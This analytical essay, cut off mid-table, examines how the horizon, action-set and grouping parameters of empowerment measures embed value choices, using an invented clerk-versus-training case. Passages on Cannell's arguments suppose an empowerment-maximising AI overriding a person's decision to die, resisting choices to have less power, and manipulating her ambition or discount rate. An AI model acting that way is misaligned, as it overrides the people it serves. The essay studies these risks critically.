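# Hidden value choices in the parameters of human-empowerment measures

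## What empowerment measures and what must be fixed before it can be computed

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure of how much the actions of an agent, such as a robot, an animal or a person, can influence what happens next. It is measured in bits, and a higher value means that the agent could bring about more outcomes or bring them about more reliably. Researchers in robotics and artificial life have used it since 2005 to give machines a goal when nobody has set them a task. More recently, several groups have proposed that an AI system should raise or protect the empowerment of the people it works with. The proposal is attractive because the calculation has no term for what those people want, but someone still has to specify how far ahead to look, what the person is able to do, and which results count as different.

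### Actions as signals

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, deals with messages sent over unreliable links, where the signal received may differ from the signal sent. It describes such a link as a channel, a table that gives the probability of each received signal for each signal sent. Empowerment describes action in the same way, with the action as the signal sent and the later state of the world as the signal received. The channel then gives the probability of each later state for each action.

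An agent's action made a difference if an observer could work out from the later state what the agent had done. An agent with many available actions therefore has no influence if they all lead to the same state. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005), which introduced the empowerment measure, gives the example of an agent that has a hundred possible actions but always perceives the same result, and so has no control over its world.

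Putting a number on this takes two steps. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty about an outcome before anyone sees it. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, four equally likely outcomes have two bits, and a coin that always lands heads has none. In general H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x. Mutual information, written I, is the drop in uncertainty about the later state S′ once an observer learns which action A the agent took:

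I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Suppose a panel has two buttons, one for a red lamp and one for a green lamp, and faulty wiring lights the wrong lamp one time in ten. An agent who presses the buttons equally often makes the two lamps equally likely, so H(S′) is 1 bit. An observer who knows which button the agent pressed still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lamp because of the wiring. The mutual information is the difference, 0.53 bits. An agent who presses the red button nine times in ten gets only 0.21 bits, since the observer could usually have guessed the lamp without knowing the button, and an agent who always presses red gets zero.

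The panel is the same in all three cases. To describe the panel and leave out the habits of whoever stands in front of it, empowerment takes the largest mutual information over all ways of choosing the actions. Information theorists call this quantity the channel capacity:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

p(a) is any assignment of probabilities to the available actions. For the faulty panel, E is 0.53 bits. If the wiring had no fault, E would be 1 bit, and if the wiring lit a lamp at random, E would be 0. When the agent acts over several steps, A is the whole sequence of n actions and S′ is the state after the last one.

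The maximum is only a score for the situation, and the agent need not act in the way that attains it. A person who could take any of five trains but takes the same one every morning still has whatever empowerment the other four give her.

### The counting rule

The formula becomes much simpler when every action has exactly one result. Knowing the action then removes all doubt about the later state, so H(S′ | A) is zero and only H(S′) remains to maximise. Uncertainty over a set of outcomes is greatest when all of them are equally likely, and N equally likely outcomes have an entropy of log₂ N. An agent can always make its reachable outcomes equally likely by choosing its actions in the right proportions. In a world without chance, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – An Introduction*, derive, empowerment is therefore just a count on a logarithmic scale:

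E = log₂ (number of distinct outcomes the agent can reach)

These outcomes make up the agent's reachable set, and each doubling of the set adds one bit.

The smallest example in the 2005 paper is an agent on an endless square grid that can step north, south, east or west, or stay put. In one step it can reach 5 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In two steps it can take 25 sequences of actions, but these lead to only 13 different cells: the starting cell, its 4 neighbours and the 8 cells two steps away. Going north then east leads to the same cell as going east then north, so the two sequences count once. Two-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits.

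When actions have random outcomes, counting the reachable outcomes is not enough, because an outcome the agent can bring about only some of the time contributes less than one it can guarantee. Researchers compute the channel capacity with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which iteratively adjusts the action probabilities until the mutual information stops rising.

Versions of the measure also differ in what they take as the outcome. In the 2005 definition, the agent commits to a whole sequence of actions in advance, and only the final state counts as the outcome. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) studies a person assisted by a robot. It lets each action depend on what has happened so far and treats the entire path of states as the outcome. In a deterministic world, this version equals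 the logarithm of the number of distinguishable paths. On the open grid, two steps give 25 different paths, which end in 13 different cells, so the same agent has 4.64 bits of empowerment under this version and 3.70 under the 2005 definition.

### From organisms to AI assistants

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv were looking for a general principle of adaptive behaviour. Designers of adaptive machines usually write a new utility function, a rule that scores situations, for each machine and task. The three researchers suspected that nature uses something more general. Evolution's feedback comes mostly through death, so it is sparse for an individual that has to choose well the first time. *Empowerment*, a companion paper from the same year, compares the sugar around a bacterium, the social rank of a chimpanzee and the money in a person's bank account. Each seems good for its own reasons, but all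 of them give their owner more options. The researchers' motto was "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Players of the board game Othello had similarly found that keeping many moves available is a good strategy.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv called the measure universal because its definition refers neither to a task nor to the meaning of any action or state, so the same formula applies to the bacterium and the account holder. Their later paper, *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), describes universality as independence from any specific external task. Salge and colleagues, in their survey, illustrate the idea with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open. They describe the measure as task-independent, with the same structure in most situations "apart from minor niche-dependent parameters". Elsewhere in the survey, though,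 they give those parameters more weight, saying that several choices remain in how to apply empowerment and that these can affect the result. The formula therefore has a good claim to be universal, but the numbers it produces depend on the parameters someone chooses.

Researchers began applying empowerment to people when they let one agent act on another's empowerment. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) proposed empowerment as a formal replacement for Isaac Asimov's fictional rules, which relied on terms such as "harm" that no robot of the time could interpret. Their robot chooses actions that keep a nearby human's empowerment high. In one simulation, a laser beam that could not hurt the robot blocked the human's way, and human empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam so that the person could pass.

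*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea with real users and compared it with the usual approach, in which an assistant guesses the person's goal from her behaviour. In one simulated test, four heavy blocks trapped a person at the centre of a grid. An assistant that chose between two candidate goals always succeeded when one of them was the true goal, and the person reached it in 2.57 steps on average. When neither was the true goal, the assistant's success rate fell to 55%. An assistant that instead raised the person's empowerment succeeded every time, in 4.8 steps. The result supports using empowerment rather than inferred goals where the guesses are likely to be wrong, although it is slower where they are right.

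Later work has made empowerment practical in larger settings by computing a different quantity. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) replaces the maximum over all possible behaviour with the influence of a person's actual behaviour, which it calls effective empowerment. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) trains a language model to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. In an 18-person study, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. This is encouraging evidence for an approximation of empowerment in one kind of work, but it doesn't show how the measure would rank whole situations in a person's life.

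Leaving goals out has drawn criticism too. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant maximising empowerment can prefer an interface that gives a person broad influence over things irrelevant to any goal she might hold, even when another interface would let her attain all of those goals. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) instead propose goal-based power, which adds up how well a person could attain each possible goal on a list.

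### The three settings

Some inputs to the calculation are facts about the person's present situation, how the world responds to each action, and how other people and machines will behave. These facts may be hard to learn, but better observation could correct a designer's mistakes about them. Someone must choose three other inputs, the settings, before the calculation can start.

- The horizon is the number of steps ahead at which the calculation compares outcomes. A discount factor, which gives later steps gradually less weight, does the same job without a sharp cut-off. Salge and Polani call the time horizon "the central free parameter".
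- The action set is the collection of actions, or sequences of actions, with which the designer credits the person. A robot that is to protect someone's empowerment needs a model of what she can do. For Ellis and colleagues, a programmer can accept or reject a suggestion, type the next piece of text, or finish.
- The grouping is the rule that sorts states of the world into outcomes. Two states in the same group count as one outcome, and two states in different groups count as two. Mathematically it is a partition: every state belongs to exactly one group.

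All three choices affect the result even in very simple cases. Du and colleagues illustrate their method with a robot that controls four doors, A to D, around a person. Opening B and C raises her empowerment. Opening A adds nothing because the door is too small for her, and opening D adds nothing because it leads to the same place as C. The result for A depends on the action set, which contains no way of squeezing through. The result for D depends on grouping outcomes by where she ends up, regardless of how she got there. Someone who cared about the route, because one passage is sunny or passes a friend's window, would count C and D separately. All four results assume a horizon long enough for her to walk to the doors.

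Klyubin and colleagues raised the difficulty with grouping from the start, asking whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The result is the same to someone who checks only which page is now open, but not to someone who also attends to the feeling in the hands. They therefore defined outcomes by the agent's own senses, so that two states count as different when the agent perceives a difference. This works well enough for a simulated creature with one sensor, but an AI system that assists a person must work from a model of her senses, and a person perceives far more than any designer would want to count. Salge and Polani accept that choosing which sensors to include amounts to deciding which differences between states of the world are relevant.

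### When a setting carries a value choice

Every formula has parameters, and most of them are harmless. To say that a parameter hides a judgment about value, one needs a test that some parameters fail. A setting carries a value choice if it meets three conditions:

1. The facts do not fix it. Two people who agree about everything in the situation, including how the world works and what the person is physically able to do, could still choose it differently without either making an error.
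2. Changing it can produce a ranking reversal, a case where changing only the setting changes which of two situations counts as more empowering.
3. The reasons for picking one value over another concern what matters in a life, such as whether next year should weigh as much as next week, or whether a change of town is a bigger change than a change of trade.

The base of the logarithm meets the first condition but not the second. Salge and colleagues use base 2 "by convention", which gives empowerment in bits. Natural logarithms would give it in nats, and the agent on the grid would have 1.61 nats after one step and 2.56 after two, instead of 2.32 and 3.70 bits. Changing the base multiplies every value by the same positive constant, so the ranking stays the same. The change could matter only in a formula that adds empowerment to something else, as Du and colleagues do when they combine it with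 a robot's other rewards. They multiply empowerment by a weight first, so a designer who changed the unit could adjust the weight to match.

Other parameters meet the second condition but fail the first. Salge and colleagues describe a motor-driven pendulum in which the motor's strength determines which of two positions has higher empowerment. With a strong motor, a new peak in empowerment appears around the position where the pendulum hangs straight down, and a controller that seeks empowerment leaves it hanging there. Changing the motor's strength can therefore reverse the ranking, but an engineer can measure the strength of an actual motor, so the facts fix this parameter.

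The number of simulated trials is a different kind of choice because it fails the third condition. Du and colleagues estimated empowerment on their grid by sampling 1,000 trajectories and counting the distinct final states. A smaller sample could miss some outcomes and reverse the ranking of two situations with nearly equal empowerment, and no fact about the person settles how large the sample should be. But the reasons for choosing a size concern computing time and accuracy, not how anyone's life goes.

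The third condition is the most open to dispute, because a designer may choose a setting for convenience without thinking about the person's life. For example, a short horizon takes less computation than a long one. But the test concerns the kind of reason that would justify the choice to someone who objected to its effects. If the short horizon led an AI system to steer a person away from a long apprenticeship, the saved computation would explain the designer's choice but not justify it. To justify it, the designer would have to say how much the person's later options are worth compared with her earlier ones. This question is close to an older philosophical dispute over whether anyone can measure freedom without judging the worth of the options.

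### The Post and the Course

A small invented case lets us vary one setting at a time. An AI system that assists one person can leave her in either of two situations. It knows everything about how both would unfold but nothing about what she wants, and its instructions are to choose the one that gives her more empowerment. Time is divided into terms of equal length. Nothing depends on chance, so the counting rule applies, and we treat her position at the horizon as the outcome.

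In the first situation, the Post, she works as a clerk for a company that owns 8 shops in different places. The work is the same in every shop. At any horizon, whether one term or ten, she can end up as a clerk in any of the 8 she chooses.

In the second, the Course, she enters a training programme that offers a two-way choice in each of five terms. After n terms she could have reached any of 2ⁿ positions, which makes 2 after the first term, 4 after the second and 32 after the fifth. Her first choice is between two occupations. Her later choices pick a specialism within that occupation, so each occupation ends up with 16 specialisms. All the training and the work that follows take place in one building.

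The AI system and its designer agree on all of this, but they still have to decide how many terms ahead to look, which of the available choices the person can really make, and whether to count two shops, or two specialisms, as one outcome or two.

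## The time horizon: how far ahead a person's options are counted

In n-step empowerment, the most common version of the measure, the outcomes are the states the world could be in after a fixed number of steps, n. In the example of the Post and the Course, one step is one term. If the designer doesn't group any states together, each of the 8 shops and each position in the training programme is a separate outcome. The Post then gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits at every horizon. The Course gives log₂ 2ⁿ = n bits after n terms until the training ends, and stays at 5 bits from then on.

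Given the same facts about the shops and the training, an AI system therefore puts the person in the Post if it looks one or two terms ahead, and on the Course if it looks four or more terms ahead. At three terms, the two situations tie.

The score at n steps depends only on the state after step n. Suppose the school forbade its trainees to leave the building for the first four terms. The person could still end up in any of 32 specialisms, so the five-term score would stay at 5 bits. It would also stay at 5 bits if every graduate had to sign a contract for life, because the contract wouldn't limit her until the sixth term.

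Choosing a horizon therefore means deciding how much each part of a person's life counts. Schooling, saving and looking after one's health usually reduce a person's options now and increase them later. An AI system with a one-year horizon would have a reason to discourage a woman from contributing to her pension, because it would count the money she can't spend this year but not the income she gets in retirement. With a forty-year horizon, it would have a reason to enforce the contribution, and perhaps to keep her from a dangerous sport or a generous gift, since the final-state score doesn't count the choices she loses in the meantime. People who agree on the facts still disagree about compulsory schooling and compulsory pensions, partly because they weigh present and future freedom differently. The horizon meets all three conditions for carrying a value choice.

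A short horizon can lead to interference too. In grid experiments by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, an assistant tried to keep another agent's choices open without knowing its goal. The assistant stepped aside and let the agent walk down a tunnel to a large reward when the planning horizon was long enough, but blocked the way when it was shorter, because the agent had few places to go inside the tunnel.

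### Discounting instead of stopping

To avoid an abrupt cut-off, a designer can use a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of an outcome once for every further step. One simple way to discount empowerment is to average it over all horizons:

E_γ = (1 − γ)(E₁ + γE₂ + γ²E₃ + …)

Eₙ is n-step empowerment, and the factor (1 − γ) makes the weights add up to 1. The Post has 3 bits at every horizon, so its average is 3 bits whatever the discount factor. The average for the Course is 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ bits, which is 2.77 bits at γ = 0.7 and 3.36 bits at γ = 0.8. The two situations tie at about γ = 0.74. The designer now chooses a discount factor instead of a number of terms, and the ranking still depends on that choice. Small differences in the discount factor have large effects over a lifetime. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, an option thirty years away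 has 21% of the weight of an option today. With 0.99, it has 74%.

Discounted empowerment is also awkward to compute. Reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards, usually handles discounting with a Bellman equation, which calculates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) explains that standard empowerment has no such recursion, so each state needs its own optimisation.

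A designer can instead compute empowerment over a short horizon and let the assistant add up the results over time. Du and colleagues' assistant uses one horizon for computing empowerment and a separate discount factor for its total reward. The discount factor can't make up for a horizon that is too short. Suppose an assistant adds up the person's one-term empowerment over all future terms, and she stays in her specialism once she has trained. The Post yields 3 bits in every term. The Course yields 1 bit in each of its five terms and nothing afterwards. The Post scores higher at every discount factor, so even an assistant that plans over decades can undervalue training.

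Using the person's own discount rate would still leave the designer with a value choice, because the designer would have to decide whether to follow that rate. A teenager who cares little about life after thirty has a steep discount rate, and many people would say that someone helping her should look further ahead than she does. An AI system would also have to infer the rate from the person's choices, and empowerment was attractive because it avoided having to infer what people want.

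Soft-horizon empowerment is another attempt to soften the cut-off. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv developed it for game-playing programs and tested it on a box-pushing game like Sokoban and a predator game like Pac-Man. In Sokoban, a player who pushes a box into a corner can never get it out. If that push comes at the last step, ordinary n-step empowerment counts the resulting position as another outcome, even though the push closes off later moves. The soft-horizon method groups action sequences that lead to similar futures into strategies, then favours the strategies likely to keep options open beyond the first horizon. This helps the program avoid dead ends just past the cut-off. The designer still has to choose how far ahead the program looks at each stage, and the method doesn't count any harm that comes later than that.

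### The last state or the whole path

Researchers call the 2005 definition open-loop because, under it, a person commits to her actions in advance, whereas people usually adjust as they go. Suppose one train goes to the coast and another to the city, and the station assigns their platforms at random each morning. A traveller who must choose a platform the night before has no influence over where she ends up, so her open-loop empowerment is 0 bits. If she can read the departure board first, she can reliably reach either destination, and her empowerment is 1 bit under a version of the measure that includes feedback.

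Researchers handle feedback with directed information, which adds up the influence of the actions so far on each new state, given the states that came before:

I(A → S) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aₜ ; Sₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the steps t. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) recommends this quantity for systems in which agent and environment influence each other. Capdepuy had redefined empowerment this way in 2011, according to the history in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026). Tiomkin, Salge and Polani's "Process Empowerment" (2025) also accounts for feedback, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues modelled their whole-path version on it. The whole-path version never gives a lower value than the open-loop, final-state form, because a person who can react to events can also ignore them, and the final state is part of the path. The older form is still used, for example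 in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026).

Counting whole paths instead of final states can reverse a ranking even when nothing depends on chance. If the company lets its clerk change shops every term, she has 8ⁿ possible histories after n terms, which is 3n bits. Only one history leads to each position on the Course, so the Course still has n bits.

| Terms ahead | Post, final position | Course, final position | Post, whole path | Course, whole path |
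|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 bits | 1 bit | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| 2 | 3 bits | 2 bits | 6 bits | 2 bits |
| 3 | 3 bits | 3 bits | 9 bits | 3 bits |
| 4 | 3 bits | 4 bits | 12 bits | 4 bits |
| 5 | 3 bits | 5 bits | 15 bits | 5 bits |

When the measure counts whole paths, the Post scores highest at every horizon, and its lead grows as the horizon lengthens. A designer who chose a long horizon to give training fair weight would instead put training further behind.

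Still, there is a good reason to count paths. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes two small worlds that have equal final-state empowerment at every horizon, though only in one of them can the agent choose an early reward and a late reward independently. Similarly, suppose one person can choose both where to study and where to live afterwards, while another person's choice of university settles where she will live. If both could end up in the same towns, the final-state count would not capture the first person's extra freedom.

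The problem with counting paths is that every small variation along the way adds to the count. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare an assistant that gives a person a board of 7 switches, unrelated to any of her goals, with one that lets her reach any of 4 goals. Over three steps, the board gives 9 bits and the useful assistant gives 3.70. By their formulas, the values at ten steps are 30 bits and 5.36 bits. If the measure counted only final states, the board's value would level off at 7 bits once all 128 arrangements of the switches were within reach.

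The horizon can also involve more than one number. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* describes a definition by Abel and colleagues with one time window for actions and another for observations. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) reports that changing the lengths of these windows and the gap between them reproduces several existing measures of control. Someone applying such a measure to a person would have to decide which years of choices to count and which years of results.

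### How researchers have chosen horizons

In robotics, the usual method has been to try several horizons and keep one that works. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2010) tested empowerment on three simulated control problems: swinging up a pendulum too heavy for its motor to lift in one go, keeping a bicycle upright, and getting a two-part robot resembling a gymnast on a bar into a handstand. The controller had no goal and always chose the action that led to the state with the highest empowerment. The pendulum and the gymnast still rose and balanced, and the bicycle stayed up from a wide range of starting positions. On the pendulum, the controller behaved much like an optimal controller that had been given the goal.

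The researchers used three steps for the pendulum and the bicycle and five for the gymnast. They "informally determined the minimum time horizon" that produced the desired effect in each case. Short horizons needed less computation, since every extra step multiplies the number of action sequences. Five actions over three steps make 125 sequences, and a fourth step would make 625. To look further ahead without adding sequences, they held each action for several ticks of the simulation. In a footnote, they acknowledge that they knew no disciplined way to set the horizon, the step length and the noise together, and relied on trial and error.

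This was a reasonable way to study pendulums, because everyone agreed that the goal was an upright pendulum. Designers of an AI system that assists a person have no agreed result to check it against. A designer who lengthened the horizon until the system recommended the Course would already have decided that the Course was better, and the measure would only reflect that decision.

### The assistance experiments of 2020

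The experiments by Du and colleagues show how much such choices can affect the results. In their grid test, the goal-guessing assistant failed when it pushed a block onto the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and both got stuck. This happened less often when the blocks trapped the person in a corner instead of the centre. In the corner test, the goal-guessing assistant succeeded in 92% of trials even when the true goal was missing from its list of two possible goals, compared with 100% for the empowerment assistant.

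The second experiment used Lunar Lander, a video game in which a player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls but couldn't see the landing site. Computing real empowerment would have been too slow, so the researchers simulated ten random continuations from each state and gave the copilot a bonus based on how widely the final positions varied. They tested this copilot with four flawed simulated pilots and compared it with a copilot trained without the bonus.

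| Simulated pilot | Landings alone | With ordinary copilot | With empowerment copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes no action | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Steers sideways but never fires the main thruster | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

The bonus helped three of the pilots and made no real difference to the one that repeated its actions. In a study with 20 human players, successful landings rose from 17% with the ordinary copilot to 33% with the empowerment copilot. Players also rated the empowerment copilot higher for the control it left them, 4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. Some commented that the empowerment copilot steadied the craft but reduced their sideways control.

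These gains depended on giving the bonus a small weight. The researchers tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 and got the best results at 0.001. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, so the player could not land. In a later comparison on grid tasks, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* found that the method matched a newer one on the easiest task but did worse than an assistant acting at random on the moderately and highly complex ones.

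One critic of human empowerment as a goal for AI took the hovering copilot as evidence that the measure is unsafe to maximise, since people often want to commit to something and give up their other options, as a pilot does by landing. Jacob Cannell, who defends the goal, replied that the game used too short a time horizon, because hovering keeps options open only for the moment. He argued that a system maximising the pilot's empowerment would land safely if fuel were limited, a crash meant death and she had years of life ahead after landing.

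Cannell is probably right about that richer case, because a dead pilot has no options. But the experiment doesn't show which of the two views is correct. The researchers reported the hovering as an effect of the weight, and did not test whether a longer horizon would stop it. The game also gives the player nothing to do after landing, so a longer horizon within the game would add no options. The critic's broader point still holds. A cut-off that is too short makes the assistant short-sighted, and one that is too long may mean it never lets a person spend her money.

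### Whether a long enough horizon makes the choice unnecessary

Cannell argues more broadly that looking far enough ahead removes most of the problem. Suppose a person's values are a discounted sum, U = Σ γᵗu(sₜ), where u(sₜ) is how much she values the state at time t. For a very wide range of u, she would do well to start by gaining health, knowledge, money and allies. As γ approaches 1, she loses less by spending time on these preparations, and the best plans for different values become more alike. An AI system that maximised her empowerment would then follow nearly the same plan as one that knew her values, without having to learn them.

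The argument explains why empowerment often seems a sensible stand-in for wellbeing. But the limit depends on strong assumptions, including that she can postpone what she values without losing it. Suppose her savings grow by 3% a year and the worth of a purchase to her is proportional to what she spends. Waiting a year multiplies its discounted worth by 1.03γ, which is more than 1 whenever γ is above 0.971. Waiting another year is then always better, so she never buys anything. Cannell accepts that an empowerment maximiser favours saving over spending, but replies that much apparent spending converts one kind of power into another, as when a dinner with friends turns money into social ties. For the remainder, such as an expensive meal eaten alone, he suggests that the AI system learn the person's short-term values and use empowerment only for the long term. The system would then still have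 to learn what she wants, and someone would have to decide where the short term ends.

The argument also depends on a very long life. Cannell acknowledges that a person's empowerment collapses at death, which limits how patient she can sensibly be. He expects future technology to remove this limit, but an assistant working now serves people with ordinary lifespans. Some values never converge, most clearly those of a person who wants to die. Cannell says that convergence fails for her, though he thinks a well-designed AI system would rightly prevent her suicide. Critics see the same case as a reason for distrust, because the system would resist any lasting decision to have less power.

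Another objection concerns what the AI system does before the measured period begins. If the period begins on Tuesday, the system could spend Monday gathering resources to give the person on Tuesday for the rest of her life. It could also spend Monday making her hungrier for power, so that she gathers more for herself from Tuesday on. The calculation has no obvious way to count the gift as good and the manipulation as bad.

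Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people would do better to produce the wealth itself than to turn her into someone who could. This only predicts which method would work better, so it doesn't protect her where changing her is easier. He also argued that the system would have to preserve her identity, since the calculation concerns the same agent throughout, and would have no incentive to alter her long-term goals. He is right that, under the strict definition, the system gains nothing by altering them, but it also loses nothing, because channel capacity does not depend on what she wants. A version based on her actual behaviour might even reward the change, if a more ambitious person used her influence more. Cannell allows one exception, that the system might have an incentive to change her discount rate to match its own. That would change how she weighs her present against her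 future, a judgment the limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Power averaged over many goals

Turner and colleagues proposed a different measure, written POWER, partly because they considered empowerment's horizon arbitrary. They were studying whether AI systems would tend to seek power for themselves, but the measure can equally describe a person's situation. It starts from a reward function R, which gives every state a number for how good it is, and takes the best discounted total an agent could achieve from its present state s. It then averages over a distribution D of reward functions:

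POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over D of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the best achievable total. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose every position in the Post and the Course gets an independent random reward, uniform between 0 and 1. In the Post, the person can go straight to the best of 8 shops and stay there. The best of 8 rewards averages 8/9, so her POWER is 0.89 at every discount factor. On the Course, when the discount factor is near 0, only her first move counts, and the better of the two positions she can reach averages 2/3, or 0.67. When it is near 1, her final specialism counts most, and the best of 32 averages 32/33, or 0.97. The Course therefore ranks below the Post at discount factors near 0 and above it near 1, much as the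 ranking reversed with the horizon.

POWER behaves better than n-step empowerment at long horizons. Turner and colleagues give a case where empowerment alternates between one value at odd horizons and another at even ones, so it never approaches a limit. For example, a ferry worker who can spend odd weeks on any of four islands but must spend even weeks at port would have 2 bits of empowerment at odd horizons and 0 at even ones. POWER changes smoothly with the discount factor and always approaches a limit as the discount factor approaches 1.

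Their theorems give Cannell's argument some support by showing that, when only long-run average reward matters, the best policies for most reward functions lead towards larger sets of lasting outcomes. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes within reach. "Most" here means that, for any reward function, the result holds for at least half of the versions made by shuffling its rewards among the states. This counts every shuffle equally, even though a person's values are not a random shuffle.

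Even at a discount factor of 1, the route through the state with more POWER is not always the best one. In another of their examples, one route leads to a state with access to three lasting outcomes, and a second leads to a state with access to only two of them. With random rewards, the first state has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. But the second route is best for two-thirds of reward functions, because going through the first state would be a detour. An assistant that maximised POWER would therefore choose the worse route for most people.

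The distribution over rewards can matter as much as the discount factor. Turner and colleagues note that a distribution that rewards only a dead end gives the dead end the highest POWER. Less extreme choices also change the ranking. Giving the 8 shops independent rewards means assuming that a person might care a great deal which shop she works in. If the designer instead treats the work as the same everywhere and gives all 8 the same random reward, the Post's POWER falls to 1/2, and the Course has the higher POWER at every discount factor. Heitzig and Potham's goal-based power replaces the distribution with a list of goals, but it also has a discount factor, which affects how readily an assistant asks for confirmation.

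## The action set: what a person is taken to be able to do

A calculation over any horizon needs a list of what the person can do. The Course's score of 5 bits assumes that she can manage a two-way choice in each of five terms. If the later material were too hard for her and she could manage only the first two choices, she could reach at most 4 positions, and the Course would be worth no more than 2 bits at any horizon. The Post is worth 3 bits, so an AI system using this shorter list would always choose the Post. If she could manage three choices, the Course and the Post would tie from the third term onwards, and if she could manage four, the Course would lead from the fourth.

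Testing could show which exams a student can pass today, but not whether her action set should also include those she could pass with a tutor or by giving up every evening for a year. That depends on how much effort and sacrifice an action may take before it stops being one of her options, and people who agree about her abilities can disagree about that limit.

### What the maximum assumes

Taking the maximum in the formula for empowerment means assuming that a person knows what every action leads to and can carry out any sequence on the list without forgetting a step or becoming discouraged. Heitzig and Potham object that the measure therefore ignores bounded rationality, the limits on what real people can work out and do.

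Cannell gives an extreme example in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. Typing some fairly short string of characters into a computer today would give a person billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Anyone can press the keys, so a naive calculation of empowerment treats that money as almost as accessible as the person's own bank balance.

A safe with a four-digit code shows how to correct the mistake. If the designer lists all 10,000 codes as actions and models the lock with its actual code, a person who has never seen the code still gets a full bit for being able to open the safe or leave it shut. If the designer instead treats the code as unknown, each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and the safe adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

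Cannell suggests counting only states that are likely or possible for a person to reach, and modelling her future actions as the output of a mind with limited computing power. But "likely" and "possible" give different lists. A shy man could speak to strangers at a party but probably won't, so those conversations are possible but not likely. Working out which actions are likely requires a forecast of his behaviour, which depends partly on what he wants.

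### Duplicate actions

Adding actions to the list doesn't always raise the score. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) shows that in a deterministic world, one action sequence for each reachable state is enough to attain the maximum, so someone with ten keys to one door has no more empowerment than someone with one key.

The same is true when actions have random results. If two actions give every outcome the same probability, merging them changes neither H(S′) nor H(S′ | A), so the mutual information stays the same. An action equivalent to choosing between two others by coin toss also adds nothing. For example, a third button that lit the red or the green lamp at random would leave the faulty panel at 0.53 bits.

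Designers have to decide which effects the person can bring about, but they don't need to worry about listing the same action twice under different descriptions. Adding an action also never lowers the maximum, because the person can always choose not to take it.

Adding buttons that do the same thing doesn't change exact empowerment, but it can change an approximation. Suppose a working panel has nine buttons for the red lamp and one for the green. Its empowerment is 1 bit, but a method based on random button presses would give only 0.47 bits. Du and colleagues' Lunar Lander copilot scored each state using ten random continuations, so its scores could be distorted in this way.

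### Movements and projects

A designer can list small bodily movements, such as pressing a key, or whole projects, such as training as a nurse. In a complete model the two lists would be equivalent, since a project is a long series of movements. In practice, just five possible movements give 15,625 possible sequences over six steps, so a designer who wants to look years ahead has to list projects.

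Defining the action set as a list of movements gives higher scores to people who can move quickly. Suppose one writer types 200 characters a minute, while another has a disability and selects 20 a minute with a switch. With 32 characters to choose from, each character is worth 5 bits, so the first writer scores 1,000 bits a minute and the second 100. If the only actions counted are projects, and the projects are writing to any one of 8 friends, both writers score 3 bits. An assistant that could give the second writer either a faster switch or the addresses of 8 more friends would choose the switch if it counted movements and the addresses if it counted projects.

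A list of projects favours lives that divide neatly into recognised activities. If the designer compiles it from job advertisements and course catalogues, it will leave out looking after a parent or drifting between seasonal jobs. The AI system would then register no loss when it took away a person's ability to live in those ways.

"Impoverished" empowerment automatically combines steps into larger actions. Anthony and colleagues proposed the method in 2011, and Salge and colleagues describe it. The program evaluates all sequences of a few steps, keeps a limited number that contribute most to empowerment, and repeats the process from the end of each one. Keeping 4 of the 125 three-step sequences, and then 4 more from each endpoint, leaves 16 six-step plans to compare instead of 15,625. Where several sequences lead to the same state, the program keeps only one. A little noise favors sequences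 that end further apart, because their possible results overlap less. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes the retained sequences as "meta-actions".

The limit was originally meant partly to save computation and partly to bring the measure closer to what a real mind could do. For a person, it becomes an assumption about how many plans she can seriously consider, and how it is applied matters as much as its size. The next table gives the scores of the Post and the Course under four action sets, assuming that the clerk can change shops each term and that the limited options are as varied as possible.

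| What she can do | Post, one term | Course, one term | Post, five terms | Course, five terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make every choice | 3 bits | 1 bit | 3 bits | 5 bits |
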